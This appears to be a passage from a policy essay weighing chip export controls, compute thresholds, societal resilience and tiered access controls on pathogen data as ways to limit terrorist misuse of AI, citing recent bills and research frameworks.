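The hearing followed a scandal over Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner. According to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), the US government suspects Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips. Members of Congress also criticised the Commerce Department, which enforces the controls, because the administration had refused to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist. The Senate committee authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

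The Commerce Department issued an interim final rule in mid-November. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal. *Congress Moves to Tighten Limits on AI Chip Sales to China* (2026), from the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, describes it as a first step towards denying Chinese companies access to clusters that could train advanced models.

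Congress may soon go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that House and Senate leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The leaders had not yet released the final text, and the bills were not yet law.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It would also address remote access to chips abroad and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Trump administration had allowed case-by-case sales to Chinese customers of the H200, which is one generation older, but Nvidia has since stopped them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought older chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further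 restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. It would give US allies 150 days to align their export rules with those of the US, and would require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned this servicing.

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for exported advanced chips. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the version that a House committee passed in March gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits at the buyer's premises. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that owners could hide evidence before an inspection they expected, which is why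 nuclear inspectors make visits at short notice.

The semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), its representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, that the company could meet the requirements. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use software that can track the chips for US government audits. This makes it hard to keep arguing that tracking is infeasible, although the software is easier to keep running on a cooperative customer's computers than on a smuggler's.

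In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), an advocacy group's chief executive gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing. If they pass, American officials will have a much better idea of where advanced chips are, but will still know little about what lawful owners train on them. A terrorist group that rents a modest amount of compute through a respectable front company might go unnoticed.

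### Who decides who may build

Advocates of an open data commons can object that controls on chips create the kind of power they fear. Whoever allocates scarce chips can reward friends or punish critics.

Recent events in Washington suggest this worry is realistic. In 2025, Nvidia lobbied against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies priority over Chinese buyers for advanced chips. The bill's sponsor says the company spent $5 million on the campaign. With White House support, Nvidia kept it out of that year's defence bill. When Huang briefly lost his job in November 2026, President Trump called him twice, and Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. A government that rationed chips in detail would give companies even more reason to build such relationships.

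Sastry and colleagues concede much of this. Besides concentrated power, the risks they list include threats to privacy and leaks of commercial or strategic secrets. They also warn that controls encourage smuggling and may lead other countries to develop separate supplies of chips. They suggest five safeguards:

1. Leave small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing alone.
2. Develop and use methods of monitoring that protect privacy.
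3. Use compute controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.
4. Regularly reconsider which technologies to control.
5. Put substantive and procedural limits on every control.

The exemption for small-scale computing would protect most universities and startups. But if a dangerous capability takes no more compute than a university project, the exemption would also protect a terrorist group. In the earlier example, the new corpus brought the dangerous model within reach of both the universities and the sect. In such a case, the government would have to watch many more developers or accept that it will miss some dangerous ones. Better data therefore makes the objection about power more serious, because effective controls must cover more people.

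The last safeguard depends on institutions that can block government decisions. The 30-day window in the AI Overwatch Act is a modest example, since it lets Congress overrule the executive on some export licences. Multiparty control would go further if the key-holders were independent, but if established developers held the keys, they could veto a newcomer.

The risk varies greatly by instrument. A government that receives reports of large training runs learns a lot about companies' plans, but it needs further powers to stop anyone. An export licence gives it more discretion. Remote shutdown is much more dangerous, because whoever controlled the licences could disable a competitor's chips or another country's data centres. A single international project would put frontier development in one institution. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence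 might build an unshakable totalitarian regime. They expect threats of sabotage from rival states to prevent such a monopoly, but those threats would do little to protect citizens whose own government used chip controls against them.

Supporters of compute governance can reply that control of chips is already concentrated. If no public authority influences who gets them, Nvidia and its richest customers largely decide, and they answer to shareholders. A government could use its influence to spread power by reserving compute for universities and smaller countries. This is a good argument for subsidised access and for public oversight of large training runs. It is a much weaker argument for remote shutdown, because that adds a new power without taking any away from the companies.

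### Compute as a stand-in for danger

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that policymakers use compute as a proxy for the risk that people will weaponize AI because compute is easy to count. A FLOP total measures how much arithmetic went into a model, but not whether the model can design a pathogen or guide a missile.

Sastry and colleagues, who support governing compute, give the ease of measuring it as one reason to do so. They also concede that narrow models, such as specialised military AI, may have dangerous capabilities despite using little compute, and that governments probably need other tools for them. President Biden's order set a much lower threshold for biological models to address this problem, but the threshold was still a count of operations. It would have covered a harmless model of plant genes above the line and missed a dangerous model of viruses just below it.

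The best reply is that compute works as a first filter. Regulators can ask how much compute a developer plans to use before there is a model to test. The performance of general-purpose models improves fairly predictably with compute, so the largest training runs are a sensible place to look for new dangers. Regulators can then test what each model can do and base any restrictions on the results. The EU's threshold already works partly in this way, because crossing it triggers a risk assessment rather than a ban. On this view, regulators shouldn't treat a model as safe just because it falls below the threshold.

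Compute also limits what people can do with a finished model. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on how many chips a country has to run its AI systems as well as on how capable the systems are. A group that wants thousands of AI agents to spend months searching computer networks for weaknesses also needs a lot of chips, even if it stole the model, whereas getting a few pages of advice on growing a pathogen takes very few. Compute controls are therefore better suited to large cyberattacks than to biological weapons, where one successful attempt may be enough. For narrow biological models, the scarce ingredient may be the laboratory measurements used in training, and counting chips will not reveal who has them.

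## The case for preparing for spread instead of preventing it

Chip controls can contain a dangerous capability only while building it takes a lot of chips. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), argues that this period is usually short. She accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists attack power grids or make biological weapons, that some would try, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions of people. But she doesn't think this means governments must indefinitely prevent such models from spreading. She thinks a serious attempt would fail and would take away a lot of people's freedom. She argues that governments should instead use the time before a capability spreads to prepare for it.

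### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner distinguishes policies with frontier targets from policies with fixed-capability targets. Tracking how fast AI is advancing is a frontier target, and a government can do it by watching the few developers with the largest clusters. Stopping novices from making smallpox in a garage is a fixed-capability target. Training the best model costs more every year, but matching any given past model becomes much cheaper, so rules against terrorist misuse must cover more and more people.

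The cost of training a model to a given capability falls as chips, training methods and data improve. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a projection that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years, or roughly a factor of four each year. At that rate, a model that first cost $100 million would cost $100,000 five years later. These figures describe general-purpose models, and a skill that depends on rare laboratory data may get cheaper much more slowly.

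Toner asks what would have happened to nuclear nonproliferation if bombs had needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could have started by watching a few mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have had to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She says an AI task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government determined to keep control would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, and would still miss more of them.

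### Adaptation buffers

In Toner's account, the adaptation buffer before a capability spreads widely can begin before any model has the capability, as soon as researchers can clearly see it coming. Governments and companies can therefore lengthen the buffer by forecasting better or delaying wide release. She supports the current practice in which companies keep their newest models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. She also supports trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. By 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models' ability to help novices create known pathogens.

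Toner's suggestions for using a buffer are deliberately broad, and many do not involve AI. To prepare for cyberattacks, they include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best available AI into defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. To prepare for biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and fund vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch.

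She thinks export controls still make sense for limiting how many actors can build frontier clusters, and that controls built into chips might help the United States and China verify an agreement. Her argument also doesn't cover loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools but none of living with machines more capable than they are. She suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation are more worried about loss of control and want only a year or two of delay, a position to which she has little objection.

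In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at cyberattacks for general release, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected technology companies access so they could strengthen their defences before others had a comparable model. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared participating American firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access. The participants more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, although the number exploited did not change.

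This is encouraging, because the firms found many more flaws without giving attackers more to use. But it doesn't show that attacks became rarer. Also, the participants were large technology firms, which can act on a list of flaws far more easily than a small hospital can. As Mosk points out, restricted access leaves firms in some countries less secure than firms in others.

### The costs of prevention

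Kapoor and Narayanan, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reach a similar view from a concern about government power. The two computer scientists were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary regulation. They give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

1. It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
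2. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, such as companies whose products criminals might misuse.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

The more of the three marks an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be. A ban on publishing a general training corpus would have at least the first two, because most of the burden would fall on librarians and researchers.

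Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Kapoor and Narayanan think it was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, and they argue that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. This goes too far for training, where advanced chips are such a bottleneck. The argument is much more convincing for use, because once somebody has published a capable model's weights, everyone else needs only enough chips to run it. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls a modest measure, but they object to the further steps governments would need to contain dangerous capabilities, such as restricting open-weight models and deciding which research people may publish.

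Kapoor and Narayanan offer two precedents. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. In the second case, the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive decisions later undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. They also acknowledge a counterexample, terrorists' use of dynamite, which led to a lasting expansion of federal surveillance.

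Both precedents show that officials can overrate a danger and miss a technology's main benefit. They are weaker evidence about biological weapons, because bomb-making instructions never allowed one person to start a pandemic.

Kapoor and Narayanan also consider nonproliferation brittle. If a country relies on a single chokepoint, one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could undo the policy, and the damage would be worse if the country had neglected its other defences. An unusually good public corpus could be that breakthrough. The other security measures in *Superintelligence Strategy* would not help if somebody released the weights of a model trained on it. Resilience spreads the work among many people, so if a company that synthesises DNA misses a dangerous order, hospitals may still detect the outbreak early and have masks in storage.

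Supporters of this approach use computer security as their main example of it working. For years, anyone has been able to download free programs that search software for flaws faster than a person can, and defenders have adopted them as standard tools. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, goes further and argues that restrictions make defenders less safe. Attackers can already remove the safety training from open-weight models. Defenders outnumber attackers, own more chips and control the software under attack, so he would give the best models to as many defenders as possible.

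### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues provide a more systematic way to plan such defences. They separate measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who gets them from adaptation, which reduces the harm without changing either. In climate policy, cutting emissions differs from building sea walls in the same way. In their framework, a harm arises in five stages: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation can interrupt any of the last three stages.

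They illustrate this with spear phishing, in which a criminal writes deceptive emails tailored to particular people. In their example the target is an arms manufacturer:

| Stage | What happens | Type of adaptation | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | A criminal uses a model to write emails to the company's staff | Avoidance | Make employees' names and contact details harder to find |
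| Initial harm | The emails get the criminal into confidential files | Defence | Train staff, flag suspicious emails and let very few people open the most sensitive files |
| Wider effects | A foreign government buys the files and copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses | Remedy | Keep some false documents among the real ones |

The company does not need to know which model the criminal used or what data went into it. Most of these measures would also work against a criminal who wrote the emails by hand, so the effort isn't wasted if the AI threat turns out to be smaller than expected.

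Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting by identifying risks, choosing and carrying out responses, and measuring whether they work. Information about training data can help identify risks, since a well-documented dataset makes some of a model's faults easier to predict. They warn that removing virology from a model may hinder students and scientists who want to fight disease. Still, they consider controls on AI itself crucial and worry that readers will take their paper as a reason to neglect them.

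### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, holds the version of this position closest to the open data movement. He fears concentrated power as much as attacks. Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) develops an idea he proposed about a year earlier, "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack without giving central authorities more power.

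Buterin thinks the two aims support each other. Where attack is easy, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe or accept a protector who may then rule them permanently. Easier defence reduces the need for a protector and gives free institutions a better chance of lasting. He criticises enthusiasts for decentralised AI who pay too little attention to defence, because spreading a technology widely may prevent one group from dominating but leaves everyone exposed if the technology favours attackers.

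Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has helped catch earlier outbreaks, pocket devices can test the air for the new virus, and any modern medical facility can soon make a vaccine from public instructions. Most people rely on filtered air. About 60 percent put on a mask when their device detects the virus and stay home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies away. The arithmetic is plausible. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, filtration that halves transmission lowers that number to 1.5, and precautions that prevent 40 percent of the remaining infections lower it to 0.9. An outbreak shrinks when the number is below one. The scenario doesn't require restricting what people know about viruses. But somebody has to pay for the filters and testers years in advance, and Buterin admits that such public goods often lack a business model.

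### What this means for open data

Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan write about models rather than datasets, but their reasoning also applies to a data commons. It implies that publishing good training data is mostly harmless if societies build their defences in time, and that resisting publication is nearly pointless.

A rough calculation shows how much resistance could achieve. Suppose a dangerous model costs C dollars to train at first, the cost falls by a factor of f each year, and an attacker can spend B dollars. The attacker can afford the model after ln(C/B) / ln(f) years. If C is $100 million, B is $100,000 and f is 4, the wait is about five years. A public corpus with a compute-equivalent gain of five would shorten it by ln(5) / ln(4) years, or about 14 months.

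Fourteen months could matter a great deal to people developing a vaccine, but the calculation assumes that the attacker trains a model from scratch. Barry measured a far shorter wait for someone who downloads a model in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If an open-weight model already has the dangerous capability, withholding an ordinary corpus gains almost nothing and deprives universities and small developers of it.

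Kembery largely agrees that small and open models will weaken compute controls, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that governments should pay more attention to data and algorithms if compute is becoming a poor means of control. Like other plans to govern data, this can work only where few people hold copies. Toner's support for limited delay would also allow a government to hold back an unusual dataset for a year or two while defenders caught up, but not to withhold it permanently.

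How much harm a release does depends on how well prepared people are when it happens. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this to models by weighing the danger from a release against the harm a society can absorb, so the same capability may be acceptable in one place and unacceptable in another. A public corpus adds a difficulty because it reaches every country at once. A country with excellent hospitals and full stockpiles might consider the risk acceptable, but an epidemic could begin in a country that has neither.

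### When threats arrive together

A society can have enough time to prepare for any one threat and still fall behind if new threats arrive faster than it can prepare for them. Suppose that a new dangerous capability appears every six months and becomes widely available a year later. An agency needs nine months to prepare for each one and can work on only one at a time. It finishes the first defence three months early and the second on time, but the third is three months late, and each one after that is another three months later. A corpus that shortened that one-year buffer would make the agency miss its deadlines sooner.

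Toner concedes that if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil, she does not "particularly like our chances". Even a single threat could be too much if someone finds a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking. Bernardi and colleagues also think AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some of the damage may be permanent. They note that societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking.

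Kapoor and Narayanan see government as the main obstacle to resilience. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and describe the US response so far as underwhelming. Resilience requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to work together, which the federal government does badly. This weakens their case considerably, because they reject nonproliferation partly for demanding so much of governments, yet their alternative needs cooperation from many more institutions. Toner sees an advantage in involving so many institutions, since a state government or a startup can begin work without waiting for an international treaty.

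Events in 2026 have put defenders under strain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that new AI capabilities abruptly increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. It made societal resilience one of its four main research areas because prevention was showing gaps. October brought so many disclosures of critical flaws that people began to call it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, mentions reports that emergency responders were struggling to keep up, and takes this as a sign that the system is working. That reading is generous, because responders would also be struggling if the backlog were growing.

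After finding a flaw, defenders also have to get the fix to users. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, showed that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Slow delivery can therefore waste a buffer that defenders have otherwise used well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to build resilience "uneven and largely untested".

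Buterin found the objection based on short timelines the most compelling criticism of his earlier essay, and it led him to accept some restrictions. He would first extend legal liability, perhaps even to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, to give them a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed a permission each week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so the bodies couldn't shut down only a rival's chips. However, any one of them could halt the whole industry by refusing to sign.

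A pause like this would require hardware that is still years from wide use. It would also be temporary, as Buterin admits, because a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly argues that preparation should reinforce the governance of AI rather than replace it. Under that approach, a government facing several threats at once might reasonably ask the owners of an especially dangerous dataset to wait, even if it did not restrict the rest of the commons.

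## The case for restricting only the most dangerous data

Some biosecurity researchers want governments to control a few especially dangerous datasets routinely, instead of asking their owners to wait when an emergency comes, and to leave nearly all other data open. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue that computing power and coding skill are now widely available, but new measurements of how a virus behaves still take money and expertise. If an attacker mainly lacks those measurements, a government may achieve more by restricting access to them than by tracking chips.

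The proposal mostly concerns biological models rather than chatbots. Developers build some of these models much like chatbots but train them on DNA instead of text. A model that predicts how a mutation changes a virus could help a vaccine designer or someone who wants to make a more dangerous virus. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who helped write the proposal, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude were not the concern. The proposal therefore addresses a more skilled attacker who wants to design something new, and does little about a novice who asks a chatbot for help with a known pathogen.

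More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on biological data after a conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting, where geneticists debated the safety of their own experiments. Their appeal was more general than this framework and predated it, although Axios reported that they had endorsed the framework itself.

### Five levels of pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could probably learn from it. The name echoes laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are otherwise unrelated.

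| Level | What a model could learn | Condition of access | Main safeguards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | The general makeup of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Access logs, alerts for unusual behaviour, download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals behave | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks in the data |
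| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause illness and resist treatment | Approval of the intended use | Trusted research environment, decoy records |
| 4 | What could make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Screening in advance | Facial recognition, fuller records of the data's origin |

Each level keeps the safeguards of the one below. At level 1, a provider might notice that someone downloaded far more than usual in the week before leaving a job. The hidden marks at level 2 would help officials trace a leak. Several three-letter DNA codes can stand for the same amino acid, so a curator can mark each copy with a different choice of codes without changing the protein it describes. However, such marks don't yet reliably survive editing. The decoys at level 3 are false records that no legitimate project should need, such as a protein that could never fold, so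 opening one triggers an alarm.

Level 1 is broader than the phrase "most dangerous data" suggests. It covers new genetic sequences from viruses that infect any complex organism, so a plant scientist who sequenced a tomato virus might have to put the result behind a login. The burden would be light, but it would fall on many people.

The higher levels depend on the assumption that functional data is especially useful for dangerous purposes. Cells and bodies are so complicated that a virus's genetic sequence may not reveal how it will behave, and a model may need measurements as well. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If such models keep improving, Bloomfield and colleagues would have to revise the levels, and there would be much less data left to control because large collections of sequences are already public.

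### Trusted research environments

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would normally work in a trusted research environment instead of receiving a copy of the data. This is a secure computer system where users run their programs on the data and take away only results that someone has checked. England's OpenSAFELY already does this for health records.

Suppose a vaccine researcher wants to train a model on level 3 data. She proves her identity, her institution signs an agreement, and reviewers approve the project. She then sends her code to an isolated machine, which trains the model and logs the job. A checker looks at the results before she can take them. She may have to leave the model behind, since Bloomfield and colleagues would bar anyone from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous material.

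Existing environments have worked for statistics on millions of patients, but they have not been shown to work for large AI training runs, which would need special clusters or help from the biggest cloud companies. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can afford to comply. They also admit that it may be impossible to hide data from a system's own administrators throughout a research project.

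The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, runs a similar system for health data called All of Us. By December 2024, more than a thousand institutions had signed agreements to use it. Researchers can train a model inside the system but cannot take it out. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by a committee of American scientists, suggests that this restriction may make All of Us a poor example for governing biological training data. Other scientists can't freely test or build on a model that must stay inside the system, and its makers depend on the system's operator. Such centralised control would be a modest concession if it covered only a few datasets, but it would become a serious one if officials kept adding more.

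Bloomfield and colleagues argue that tight control of this data would make open models safer to release. Some developers already leave virus data out of their models, but anyone who downloads the weights can try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. If attackers couldn't get the necessary data, developers could publish more models and would need fewer built-in safeguards. That would give advocates of a commons good reason to accept narrow restrictions. But the scheme covers only newly created data, so it protects only against capabilities that existing data can't supply. Researchers have already used existing sequences to restore some of one model's missing knowledge.

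### Data as a more durable object of control

In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) make a broader case for governing data. They argue that limits on a model's size or training compute soon go out of date, because developers keep learning to get better performance from smaller models and less compute. In one of their examples, a model with 170 million parameters outlined objects in photographs more accurately than a model with three billion, scoring 81.7 against 73.4 on a standard test. In another, accuracy on an image-recognition test rose from 81.8 to 84.4 percent in less than a year, while the number of operations needed to classify one image fell by 42 percent. The second example is only indirect evidence about limits on training compute, because it doesn't count the operations needed to train the model.

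They argue that data is a more durable target for regulation because even an enormous model needs something to learn from. A model trained only on Shakespeare might never be able to reason about chemical weapons, however large it was. Existing laws also cover some of the material that worries governments most, including classified documents and images of child sexual abuse, so regulators could apply those laws to training data without a new definition of a dangerous model.

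Gupta and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model can produce dangerous information. It can retrieve something from its training data, or it can derive something new by combining harmless facts, as a student might design a toy rocket from separate physics and chemistry textbooks. Removing a dangerous document prevents a model from retrieving it but may not prevent derivation. Users can also give a trained model new documents, so controlling the training data is not enough by itself.

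They say their argument would need revisiting if models learned to reason without memorising information, or if developers could shrink a large dataset to a handful of examples. Models have become much better at deriving answers since 2024, which weakens the argument in fields such as programming, where a model can run its code and correct it. But the National Academies' committee points out that although a program can master chess without new data because the rules are fully known, most of the rules connecting a gene to its effects are unknown. Biological models have to learn those rules from measurements, so data controls are likely to stay effective longer in biology than in other fields.

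### From data producers to finished tools

Hausenloy and colleagues propose five controls for different points in the data supply chain, to be introduced in three phases. In the first phase, people who publish hazardous information would add canary tokens, which are unique strings of characters hidden in a page or file. The publisher would register each token with a regulator, who would privately tell AI developers what it meant. Developers would have to search their training data for these tokens and exclude anything that contained one. This would be cheap and would help careful developers avoid material they didn't want. But a malicious developer could delete the tokens, and a leaked register could direct people to the hazardous pages.

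The second phase would give governments two more sources of information. Developers above a certain size would have to disclose their training data to an auditor, and data sellers would have to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Small developers would be exempt from disclosure to spare them the expense. This exemption would leave the same gap as a compute threshold, since someone who fine-tuned a downloaded model on a small dangerous dataset would probably be exempt.

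Hausenloy and colleagues would add compulsory filtering and dataset security only if the earlier measures proved insufficient. Government agencies would set the filtering criteria and auditors would check the results. People would disagree about what to remove, since a model may, for example, need examples of racist writing in its training data to recognise it. The security rules would require companies to guard training data as carefully as model weights, because a thief with enough compute could use the data to build a similar model. Companies already have commercial reasons to protect this data.

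None of these measures would stop an unregulated developer from generating dangerous synthetic data with its own model and sharing that data. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore consider international coordination essential.

Governments and developers can also control the tools that people build from the data. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, sort such tools into four risk levels and would release only those in the lowest level fully and openly. They would give complete copies of the riskiest tools only to users with a specific project that required them. Any legitimate user with a reason for access could use the same tools through the developer's server, because the developer could watch for suspicious requests and keep the safeguards in place.

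Carter and Butchello also point out that someone with a model's code, its training data and enough compute can make an equivalent model. A developer who withholds only the weights is relying on the cost of training to keep others out, and that protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. Withholding the data as well makes the developer less dependent on the price of chips.

Identity checks tend to favour researchers at rich, established institutions over those at new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. Several of the experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria for this reason, and one thought a person should assess what users submit, rather than an automated check. Carter and Butchello add that people who lack the hardware or skill to run a downloaded model can use one through a server, so a less open tool can be easier to use.

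### Who draws the line

The National Academies' committee doubts that anyone can identify the risky data in advance. Researchers can't easily tell which features of the training data a neural network uses to make a prediction. The network might learn from the same measurements what makes one virus more harmful and what makes another safe enough to carry a vaccine. The committee concludes that the main option would be to exclude large amounts of data, which would be impractical and more likely to hinder research.

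Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their levels are hypotheses and want researchers to test them by training models with and without particular kinds of data. They would then leave the detailed rules to an independent Pathogen Data Board that includes experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The scientist in charge of a project would classify its data before collecting any, and a committee would review the decision by a fixed deadline. The Board itself would review the most worrying experiments, and scientists could appeal to an independent body.

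The design draws on complaints about the NIH, whose committees can take months to decide who may use patients' genetic data. Scientists have called some of the decisions arbitrary, and appealing them is difficult or impossible. The NIH also funds much of the research it oversees, so Bloomfield and colleagues want a board that neither funds the scientists nor is hostile to them.

They criticise earlier research rules as too vague because the rules ask scientists whether an experiment could be "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. But their own levels use the same phrase, covering data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system certain things. They expect the Board to replace this wording with objective tests, such as the family of virus and the amount of data. Until it does, scientists would face much the same uncertainty as under the earlier rules.

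Free expression is a harder problem. Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to bind all scientists, since dangerous research also happens outside government-funded laboratories. A government can fairly easily attach conditions to a grant, but forbidding a privately funded scientist to publish her own measurements is censorship in advance, which American courts rarely allow. Quick decisions and a right of appeal would protect her from a careless official, but they don't settle whether the government should have this power. The best defence is to keep the class of controlled data very small, and Bloomfield and colleagues say governments should be wary of any barrier to data access.

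### The COVID-19 test

In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia academic asked how the framework would have worked in early 2020. On 10 January, scientists openly shared the first genome of the new virus. Within weeks, researchers around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech used such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Under the framework, much of the functional data might have belonged at level 3 or 4.

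Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that was causing a significant outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread. An expert panel would have had to decide on the exception before the danger was clear, and the decision might have been needed before the panel had ever met. Even a short delay could have slowed work on vaccines and tests.

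The genome itself would probably have been at level 1. Scientists already register before using GISAID, a widely used database of virus genomes, so a similar check need not have taken much time if the system was already running. Access to the functional studies is the greater worry, because vaccine companies would have needed approval and might have had to work inside a trusted research environment.

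The academic supports the framework but wants an exception that doesn't need a committee's approval. A government could, for instance, lift the restrictions automatically whenever a new virus began infecting people, and let the committee restore them later. Restoring them would not retrieve copies people had already made, so every outbreak would permanently release some data. That may be acceptable when a virus is already spreading and doctors urgently need to understand it.

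### Data that is already public

Nobody can take back data once it is published, so Bloomfield and colleagues apply their scheme only to new data. The scheme's value therefore depends on how much of the dangerous data does not exist yet. The findings of a National Academies committee are somewhat encouraging here. The committee found that well-curated biological data was scarce, apart from genetic sequences and protein structures, and in early 2025 it knew of no dataset that could train a model to design a virus from scratch.

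The committee nonetheless preferred monitoring to restriction. It recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the government looks for a capability when a dataset that could enable it appears. If researchers established clear links between viral sequences and the severity of disease, for example, officials would test whether models could now design more harmful viruses. If a model could, they would watch for attempts to use it. The committee also wanted federal agencies to create more public biological data for AI, partly because the same data helps scientists detect outbreaks and design treatments.

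Monitoring places very little burden on researchers until there is a warning sign, but if an agency first notices a dataset after publication, it is too late to contain it. Officials would need to hear about datasets while they are still being planned, as they would under Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal to classify data before anyone collects it. A government could require such notice without deciding in advance to restrict anything.

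Both approaches might miss a danger that comes from data already in circulation. Later in 2025, another team used genome models to design new viruses that infect bacteria, which Bloomfield and colleagues cite as an example of what models can do with sequences alone. Pannu argues that people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do, so it is worth trying to prevent the worst outcomes even if nobody knows when they might happen. This is a good reason to guard new functional data, which is expensive to replace, but a weaker one for restricting new sequences that closely resemble millions of public ones.

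### American policy in late 2026

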